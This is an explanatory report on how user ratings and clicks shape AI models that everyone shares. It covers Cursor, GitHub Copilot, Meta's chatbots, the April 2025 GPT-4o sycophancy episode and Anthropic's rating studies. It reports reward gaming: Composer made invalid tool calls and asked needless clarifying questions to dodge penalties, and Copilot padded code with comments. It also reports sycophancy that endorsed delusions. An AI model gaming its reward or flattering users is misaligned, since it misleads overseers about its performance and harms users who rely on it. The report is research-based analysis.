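In experiments with a small version of the chatbot, training directly on users' ratings brought no significant improvement. The researchers then generalized from the ratings by training a reward model on them alone and using it to label all the chatbot's replies, including the many that nobody had rated. Training on those labels raised the share of replies that their main reward model classified as good from 83.3% to 89.5%.

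Xu and colleagues then retrained the full chatbot on labels from their main reward model, which combined users' ratings with crowdworker judgments and safety data. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the new chatbot's replies to be good, up from 85.3%. These replies came from conversations that the reward model had not trained on, so the improvement extended beyond the exchanges people had rated. In a comparison covering 957 conversations on the public website, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new chatbot's replies, compared with 2.12% for the older chatbot, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%.

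This is good evidence that feedback from some users can help others, though part of the improvement came from the crowdworkers. BlenderBot 3 was also a weak chatbot by today's standards, and it made obvious mistakes that users could report. When a chatbot rarely talks nonsense, ratings may reflect tone more than quality.

Meta later relied less on users' reactions in its social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that Meta tried hearts and other signals but kept only thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation. Paid annotators' preferences remained the main reward. In week-long live tests, seven of the eight models released this way increased both the number of people engaging with the chatbots, by up to 8.8%, and how much they engaged, by up to 19.4%. Ratings from ordinary users were therefore not essential for making a chatbot more popular.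 Meta also limited each chatbot character to 3% of the training conversations, which kept fans of a few popular characters from dominating the data.

### Training on accepted and rejected code

The code editor Cursor uses a model called Tab to predict a programmer's next edit. The feedback is whether the programmer accepts the prediction by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step, so one programmer's choices in the morning can affect what others see that afternoon.

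Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. The model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. Cursor sets this threshold for everyone. A programmer who is happy to see long shots would prefer a lower one.

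Cursor's retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many in total as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had previously accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. This benefits anyone who found the rejected suggestions distracting, including people who had just started using Cursor.

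The acceptance rate is also easy to inflate. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, about a competing editor, points out that a company could raise it by showing only suggestions users are almost certain to accept, even if these appear once an hour. Cognition therefore kept the frequency of suggestions constant and tried to increase the amount of code users accepted. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a different problem. GitHub originally optimized its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. A later model increased that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

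Companies can have the same problem even when they don't use clicks as a reward. GitHub trained Copilot to produce correct, relevant and helpful code, but an early version learned to add too many comments, so GitHub had to add a penalty for unnecessary comments.

Cursor trains Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, on users' later responses to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that turns these responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In live tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much difference a programmer would notice.

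Cursor also describes two ways Composer gamed its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced the number of edits, but the team noticed and changed the reward.

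Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to cheat, because people with work to finish will not tolerate it and each attempt serves as a bug report. This is plausible when the cheating gets in the user's way, as a broken tool call does. It is less convincing when the model asks a clarifying question to avoid a penalty, because the user can't know why it asked and may find the question considerate.

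### Programmers who want different defaults

Programmers can disagree about a tool even when each can judge its suggestions accurately. When Cognition interviewed users about its new model, some called the model too aggressive while others wanted it to be bolder. Cognition had been choosing a middle setting for everyone, and responded by letting users choose how aggressive the suggestions should be.

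GitHub found the same split over Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes anywhere in a file. Some developers wanted fewer interruptions and others wanted constant suggestions. GitHub concluded that there was "no universal preference" and aimed for a default that suited most people. The table gives live test results for three releases in 2025, each compared with the version then in use. The last column multiplies the first two, assuming that GitHub's figures are relative changes and that acceptance is the share of shown suggestions that users accept.

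| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hidden by users | Total accepted (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

November was the best release by acceptance rate, but users probably accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. Only the April release clearly increased the number of edits they used. The quieter releases improved the default for developers who disliked interruptions but made it worse for those who had asked for a more assertive model.

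GitHub used another AI model to grade this model during training, so users' clicks did not directly set the reward. But users' complaints led GitHub to make the May model less eager, and their reactions in live tests helped GitHub decide which versions to release. Some users can therefore change a shared default even when their ratings never enter the training data.

### Approval compared with a result that users can check

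A heart records how someone feels about a reply when they read it, and it usually stays in the data even if the answer was false. Programmers also accept code suggestions quickly, but they then have to work with the code, and they usually delete or rewrite it if it fails to run. Measuring how much of the suggested code remains can therefore correct some hasty approvals.

This helps explain why the coding companies could switch from measuring whether users accepted code to measuring whether they kept it, once the companies saw the problem with the first measure. Meta had no similar way to check whether a comforting reply had helped anyone. It could have asked users a week later, but few would probably have answered, and those who did might not have known whether the reply had helped.

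Results that users can check still miss some problems. Code with a security flaw may run well and stay in place for years, and the flaw may harm someone who uses the finished program but never sees the editor. Results also don't show what the model did not do, which is why Composer could avoid penalties by asking questions. To discourage this, a developer has to decide how heavily to penalize an unnecessary question or a missing suggestion.

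### How much written feedback adds

Users can also explain what is wrong in their own words. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much these comments help a model fix an answer. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts. In one example, they removed the condition that limited a database command to inactive accounts, so the command would delete every user. They asked a larger and a smaller model to improve each answer, with and without a comment that explained how to fix the error. They repeated the test on 1,000 examples of real feedback from users' conversations.

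| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Feedback therefore raised the share of cases resolved by 9 to 35 percentage points. The results for planted errors are more reliable because the researchers knew the correct answer. For real conversations, an AI judge checked whether the new answer addressed the user's comment, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators.

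Less detailed comments helped less. In a smaller test on planted errors, full explanations raised the repair rate by 9 points for the larger model and 32 for the smaller one. Saying only that the answer was wrong, roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, raised it by 3 and 10 points respectively.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much an answer improved after a user complained about it, so their figures do not show how much an update trained on pooled feedback would help the next person who asks. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they did not retrain either model to test this.

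A provider could also lose much of the benefit if it relies on AI judges to choose which corrections to train the shared model on. In real conversations where only the answer revised with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that answer in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge tended to favor improvements in style over corrections of substance.

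Many comments should not affect other users. The researchers used a model to sort the real feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the classifications in a sample of 165. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and only later said that it should be vegan. If a provider trained on that correction without the context, other people who asked for pasta might get vegan recipes too.

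## Case report: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to everyone and learned about the side effects from complaints, whereas Meta measured the side effects of its heart-trained chatbots in a controlled trial. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared late on April 29, according to VentureBeat (2025). The second, longer and more cautious, appeared on May 2. Journalists later interviewed employees about the decision to release the update, and their reports differ from OpenAI's version in some places.

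### Five days in April

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, April 25. Users soon posted screenshots. VentureBeat describes one in which a user jokingly proposed a business selling excrement on a stick, and ChatGPT called the plan genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the chatbot praised that user's clarity and self-trust. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

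OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and decided by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Tuesday afternoon that all free users had the older version back and that paying users should get it later that day, Fortune reported. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the new default reached many people who had never rated a reply.

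The version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Inside the company, the April update was called HH and the late March version it replaced was called GG. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI did not restore a version earlier than GG because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

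Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH alone doesn't explain these cases, since it was in use for only about five days and the crises continued through the spring and summer. In March, before the update, Altman was already receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

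### What OpenAI thinks went wrong

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not explain what the primary signal measured.

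OpenAI called this explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each of the changes "may have played a part". It said that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The earlier example of the short story shows how two harmless changes can combine badly. A frank comment scored 3 for quality and 1 for approval, and a flattering one scored 2 and 3. Training favors flattery once approval has more than a third of the total weight. Suppose that approval starts at 0.20 and that each of two changes effectively adds 0.08:

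| Changes made | Weight on approval | Frank comment | Flattering comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| Either one alone | 0.28 | 2.44 | 2.28 |
| Both | 0.36 | 2.28 | 2.36 |

Each change passes when tested alone, but together they cause the model to flatter users. It makes little sense to single out one change as the cause, because leaving out either would prevent the problem.

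Other accounts attribute more of the problem to users' ratings. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, said much the same in a Reddit Q&A, according to VentureBeat. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found a single cause, which was that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The May 2 post is more cautious than these accounts and is the only one that describes the training in detail.

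### How much the clicks contributed

OpenAI's account is good evidence that users' ratings can change the default model for everyone, because only the company could have observed every step. It collected the ratings, turned them into a reward, trained the model on that reward and released the result. It then named the reward as a likely contributor to a fault that hundreds of millions of people could encounter.

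The thumbs signal's contribution is unknown. To measure it, OpenAI would have to train the same update again without that signal and compare the two versions. If the changes interacted, it would also have to test other combinations, and testing every combination of four changes would take 16 versions. OpenAI reported no such comparison in either post. Its separate tests of each change can't show the signal's effect, because none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Meta's trial varied only the weight on hearts, so it is much better evidence about the size of an effect, although Meta measured different behavior in a different chatbot.

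If GG, the version before the update, was already too flattering, the signal added in April cannot be the whole explanation. But other kinds of user feedback may have influenced the model earlier. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; reposted at length in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*) describes a method that OpenAI staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices.

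People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on these choices were barely better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's own tests. The same versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. Use of ChatGPT also rose, by what one of these people called "a 'wow' bump". OpenAI's first post also describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of training rather than something new in April. User feedback may therefore have been making GPT-4o more agreeable for months, with the April signal adding to the effect. If so, the May 2 post understates the overall role of user feedback because it covers only one update. The available accounts can't confirm this, because none of them reports how flattering GPT-4o would have been without any training on user preferences.

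### Why the checks approved the update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update with slightly different training recipes and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. The engineers then A/B tested these on some of ChatGPT's users. Users preferred the answers from one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back the next day after using it.

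None of the formal tests measured sycophancy. Results from tests of the model's general behavior looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so a model could pass them even if it told a well-meaning person to act on a bad idea. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and chatbots that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The gap was odd because OpenAI's own Model Spec included an instruction not to flatter people, and its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

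Some of the staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI says that these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report instead that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem on Slack and never entered it in the formal test results. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its post suggests. According to Schechner and colleagues, some staff had also warned earlier that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe.

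OpenAI then had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions. It released the model because the users who had tried it liked it. In the May 2 post, it called this decision "the wrong call" and said that interpreting user feedback correctly was its responsibility.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Suppose users choose between 100,000 pairs of answers and prefer the new model's answer 52% of the time. The standard error is about 0.16 percentage points, so the preference is almost certainly real. But more data can't correct a bias that the test shares with the new reward signal.

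OpenAI has not explained why people in the test liked a model that so many others ridiculed a few days later, but there are several plausible reasons. Compliments can be pleasant at first but irritating by the tenth in a day, and a comparison between two answers captures only the first reaction. An average can also rise when most people are slightly pleased and a few are appalled. Finally, the people who post screenshots are not a random sample of users, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's "most vocal users".

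The rollback also favored some users over others. Jang said that some people had liked the model's outgoing, emoji-filled style, especially for brainstorming and design, while others found it off-putting. Restoring the older weights removed this style along with the endorsement of delusions, so people who liked the style lost it as a default. OpenAI had good reason to overrule those users where the model was endorsing delusions, but that reason doesn't apply to emojis in a brainstorming session.

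### Which promises OpenAI kept

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to do the following:

- test for sycophancy before each launch
- treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some users opt in to trying new versions early
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when training on feedback

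The first promise has the clearest evidence behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released with the model on August 7, reports that OpenAI scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early live tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

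These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the company called the live ones preliminary. If it used similar scoring for training and testing, part of the improvement may come from the model learning to satisfy the scorer. Even so, in about three months OpenAI went from not measuring sycophancy at launch to training against it. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

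It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now blocks launches over behavior. The GPT-5 system card gives sycophancy scores but no threshold for holding the model back. OpenAI promised early opt-in testing only "in some cases", so a launch without it would not break the promise. OpenAI also promised to announce changes, but it withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 without warning, which went against the spirit of that promise, if not its wording.

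The evidence on training with user feedback is mixed. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from having too much influence, but the article gives no figures. In December 2025, under pressure from Google, Altman sent staff a memo asking them to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach and could now benefit from it. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. User signals also affect GPT-5 through its router, which decides which of several models answers each message. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include users' preferences and their decisions to switch models.

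### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, and the next day people were complaining that GPT-5 lacked personality, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). The loudest users in April had wanted a less effusive chatbot, but in August the loudest were those who missed GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had felt human.

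Some people who complained about GPT-5 wanted something other than warmth. Altman explained in a post on August 8 that the router had failed for part of the launch day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, and others were annoyed by usage limits, which Altman promised to double. The number of angry posts is therefore a poor measure of how many people wanted a warmer default.

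Altman quickly relented, saying in the same post that ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, could keep GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it. On August 12 he announced that the model was back in the standard menu for all paying customers and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that he also said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on.

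Offering both models is a sensible response to a conflict over the default, since people who like GPT-4o can use it without changing what anyone else gets. But OpenAI offered the choice only to paying subscribers. Vulnerable subscribers could also choose the more flattering model, and those who depend on a chatbot's approval are perhaps more likely than others to do so.

The protest also affected people who had stayed with GPT-5. In August, Altman said OpenAI was working to make GPT-5's personality warmer, but less polarizing than GPT-4o's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped"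 the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It listed improvements to their personality and support for creative work, and new settings for tone and warmth. Paying customers had therefore influenced the shared default by complaining, as developers had done with GitHub's Copilot.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption is probably too low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the number of daily users in the hundreds of millions. With 300 million daily users, 0.1% would be 300,000 people.

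The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could choose it. Only paying subscribers could select models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. That is still a small minority, and keeping an old model running for them costs money, but the percentage doesn't measure how much they cared about keeping it.

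The users who cared most protested again. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a podcast host interviewing Altman in February received thousands of messages about GPT-4o during the recording. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement but kept GPT-4o available to developers through its API, which some former users have used to build their own versions of the chatbot.

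## Records and surveys: who gives feedback and what they reward

The people who protested over GPT-4o gave their reasons in public. But most feedback reaches a provider through a button under an answer, and only the provider can see who pressed it. Outsiders have to rely on surveys, experiments, and what providers choose to publish about their records.

### Who uses the feedback buttons

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 84.2% said they had used at least one feedback feature: 76.0% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 62.9% had said whether a regenerated answer was better than the original, and 29.0% had written a comment. More than half of those who gave thumbs ratings said they did so about half the time or more when using ChatGPT.

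Ordinary users almost certainly rate far less often. Meta AI's users, for example, put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages. Cooper and Zafiroglu wanted to hear from people who gave feedback, so they advertised on their own social media accounts, in forums for programmers and AI enthusiasts, and on a Discord server about ChatGPT. They recruited more respondents through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, after a screening survey about chatbot use and feedback. They acknowledge that the sample does not represent ChatGPT's users, or even those who give feedback.

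More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63.1% were men. About two-thirds lived in Europe, including the UK, while Asia and the Americas together accounted for at most 12%. Before ChatGPT, 41.0% had worked with AI or data science tools, and 21.3% worked or had worked in the field. In surveys from that spring, only about 15% of American adults had tried ChatGPT, so the respondents were early adopters.

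In the sample, daily users were more likely to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to write comments. Commenting also varied by region. These relationships were fairly weak, at 0.15 to 0.19 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a complete one. The survey can't show much about how raters differ from people who never rate, because only about 80 respondents had given no feedback. Of those, 35% said they didn't know they could, which was the most common reason. Some silent users are therefore not free riding, and a more visible button might be enough to get their feedback.

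Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 people who had written comments why they wrote their most recent one. Their main motives were to contribute to AI development, to comment on a particular use, to report a bug and to suggest a feature. Social or ethical concerns came last among the listed motives, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful answers when it launched ChatGPT and had run a competition to encourage them. Cooper and Zafiroglu think the design of the feedback features steers people towards commenting on performance. That is plausible, but they didn't compare designs, and users may simply run into more bugs than ethical problems.

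The design excludes people who don't use ChatGPT. If they are harmed by what it told somebody else, they can't rate that answer. At the time of the survey, users also couldn't change a rating after submitting it, even if they later learned that the answer was wrong.

Only about 20% of respondents had shared feedback on ChatGPT through other channels, mostly Twitter. The respondents were keen users, so the people who post about a chatbot are probably a small and unusual share of its users.

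More recent figures are hard to find on the share of conversations that users rate and on how raters differ from other users by country, language or age. Cooper and Zafiroglu wrote that the number and characteristics of ChatGPT's raters were not freely available. Anthropic warns that people who rate Claude may not be typical of its users and probably over-report conversations that went very well or very badly, but it gives no breakdown with this warning.

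Independent researchers can't easily fill this gap. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold the data on how people use AI, and that public collections of conversations lean towards casual use. In spring 2026 it let three outside groups study roughly 250,000 Claude conversations through a tool that showed them only aggregate results. The groups chose to study collaboration, users' feelings and programmers' productivity. None studied who gives feedback, so outsiders still can't measure the participation gap of a commercial chatbot.

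### What Claude's users rated highly

Anthropic's records show more about what raters reward. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might undermine a user's judgment. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three risks. They measured how common the risks were in 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025.

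| Risk | Example | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms that the user is under surveillance | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 210 |
| Distorted value judgments | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and says to leave | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 190 |
| Distorted actions | Claude writes every message to a love interest, and the user sends them unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 110 |

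Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The risks were concentrated in certain subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each risk, they calculated the share of moderate and severe conversations that received a thumbs-up instead of a thumbs-down. This share was higher for every risk than the average for all rated conversations, and the pattern was consistent across subjects.

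Users asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", usually got what they had asked for, and seldom objected to the reply. Claude most often risked distorting their beliefs by agreeing sycophantically, and rarely by inventing things outright.

Risky conversations could still get higher ratings because of who chooses to rate them, even if people didn't like the answers more. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with an ordinary conversation and 60% with a risky one. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, both kinds get 60% thumbs-up. If satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied ones to rate a risky conversation, its thumbs-up share rises to 75% with no change in satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't observe how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

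The grades are somewhat uncertain. More than 95% of Claude's grades were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, so Claude may have graded some mild cases as moderate. Some moderate cases may also have been harmless. For example, regularly asking Claude what to do about significant decisions counts as a moderate risk to a person's actions, but many people who do this may get good advice.

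### Ratings after the harm was done

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the risk had become real. Some users told Claude that they had sent a message it wrote and immediately regretted it, or that they should have listened to their own intuition. The share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below average in conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments, but stayed above average in those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief.

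This is the best evidence in the records that a rating can differ from the same person's later opinion, but part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. The signs of distorted actions and value judgments often included regret, and people who express regret are less likely to give a thumbs-up. The signs of distorted beliefs included statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. The low ratings for actual distorted value judgments may also come from few conversations, because the researchers detected no such cases in the other dataset, the 1.5 million conversations from December.

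The finding about beliefs matters more for training, because it suggests that feedback often can't correct this kind of mistake. Someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong and can say so, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy against them has no reason to complain and may press thumbs-up out of gratitude. In the December sample, signs of adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of regretted or otherwise distorted actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since users who regret an action may never return to tell Claude.

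The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues can't say why it rose. The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual and may have had several causes. Better models may have given people fewer technical failures to report. For instance, if 50 of 1,000 ratings concern risky conversations and 500 concern technical failures, the risky ones make up 5%. If better models reduce the failure reports to 200 and the other ratings stay the same, the same 50 make up about 7%. A provider that kept training on all its ratings would then give more weight to personal conversations without having decided to.

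### Whether the reward model shared the users' taste

High ratings affect other people only if they influence training, so Sharma and colleagues tested one of the reward models that Anthropic uses to train its assistants. Anthropic had trained that model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, not simply to predict thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

They first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to undermine the user's judgment, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 marked the ones that undermined the user's judgment. The researchers then used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger groups of replies. This method, called best-of-N sampling, imitates increasingly strong training on the reward model's scores without changing any weights.

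The share of harmful replies picked by Anthropic's reward model changed little when it had more replies to choose from. If half of the replies are harmful, a scorer that always avoids harm will find a harmless one among four about 94% of the time. A scorer whose scores don't depend on harm will pick a harmful one half the time, however many replies there are. Anthropic's reward model behaved much more like the second scorer.

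The raters' apparent preference for these answers was therefore largely absent from this reward model, which suggests that a provider can dilute or counteract it. But the reward model didn't protect users either, so any tendency the chatbot already had would survive this stage of training. When marking replies, Opus 4.5 sometimes gave different verdicts on ones with no apparent difference, which would make a real preference harder to detect. The test also covers only one company's model, on prompts the researchers chose for their difficulty.

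### Experiments on flattery and apologies

Experiments can show what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently, which records can't. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 American participants.

In two of the experiments, people imagined being at fault in an everyday conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to take the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do, and another to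 be more critical.

The table gives the effect of approval in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality rating for the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
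| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chat is closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects. Users of the approving chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior. They also trusted the chatbot more.

Training could turn the 0.46-point difference in quality ratings into a large difference in how often a model approves. If ratings followed a bell curve with the spread implied by the confidence interval, a random user of the approving chatbot would have given a higher rating than a random user of the critical one about 59% of the time. If people comparing the two kinds of reply also chose approval 59% of the time, training with the light penalty used earlier (β = 0.1) would raise the share of approving answers from 50% to 97%. This is only an illustration, because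 Cheng and colleagues didn't collect such comparisons or train a model on the ratings.

The participants were poor judges of how the replies affected them. Many described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Those who saw their adviser as more objective were also more strongly affected. People who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought it came from a person, but it influenced them just as much. Changing the tone made no significant difference to their judgments either, so making a chatbot sound less friendly would probably not solve the problem on its own.

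Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, because the effects remained after they controlled for age, personality and other traits. An average effect can't show that nearly everyone responds, but it suggests that the problem extends well beyond the small group of gameable users in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

### The person on the other side of the conflict

When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view.

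The externality extends beyond the chatbot's users. Suppose a man in Ohio presses thumbs-up because ChatGPT told him he was right to skip his brother's wedding. His rating is pooled with many like it to update the model, which then tells a woman in Oregon that she doesn't owe her sister an apology. The sister is also harmed. She may never have used a chatbot, and even if she has, she can't rate a conversation she never saw.

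The size of this harm is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues measured what people wrote and intended to do during the study, not whether they later reconciled. They did not include neutral replies as a comparison, because participants often took them as approval. Some of the gap may therefore exist because criticism made people more willing to apologize, rather than because approval made them less willing.

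It is also unclear how many participants in the live chat owed anyone an apology. In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. A crowd had judged the person to be at fault in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had heard the other side of the real ones, so the chatbot may have been right to approve of what some participants did.

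### The case for taking ratings at face value

One view is that ratings express what people value, so researchers who call the preferred answer harmful are substituting their own values for the users'. For example, someone who wants sympathy after a bad day isn't making a mistake by preferring a sympathetic answer.

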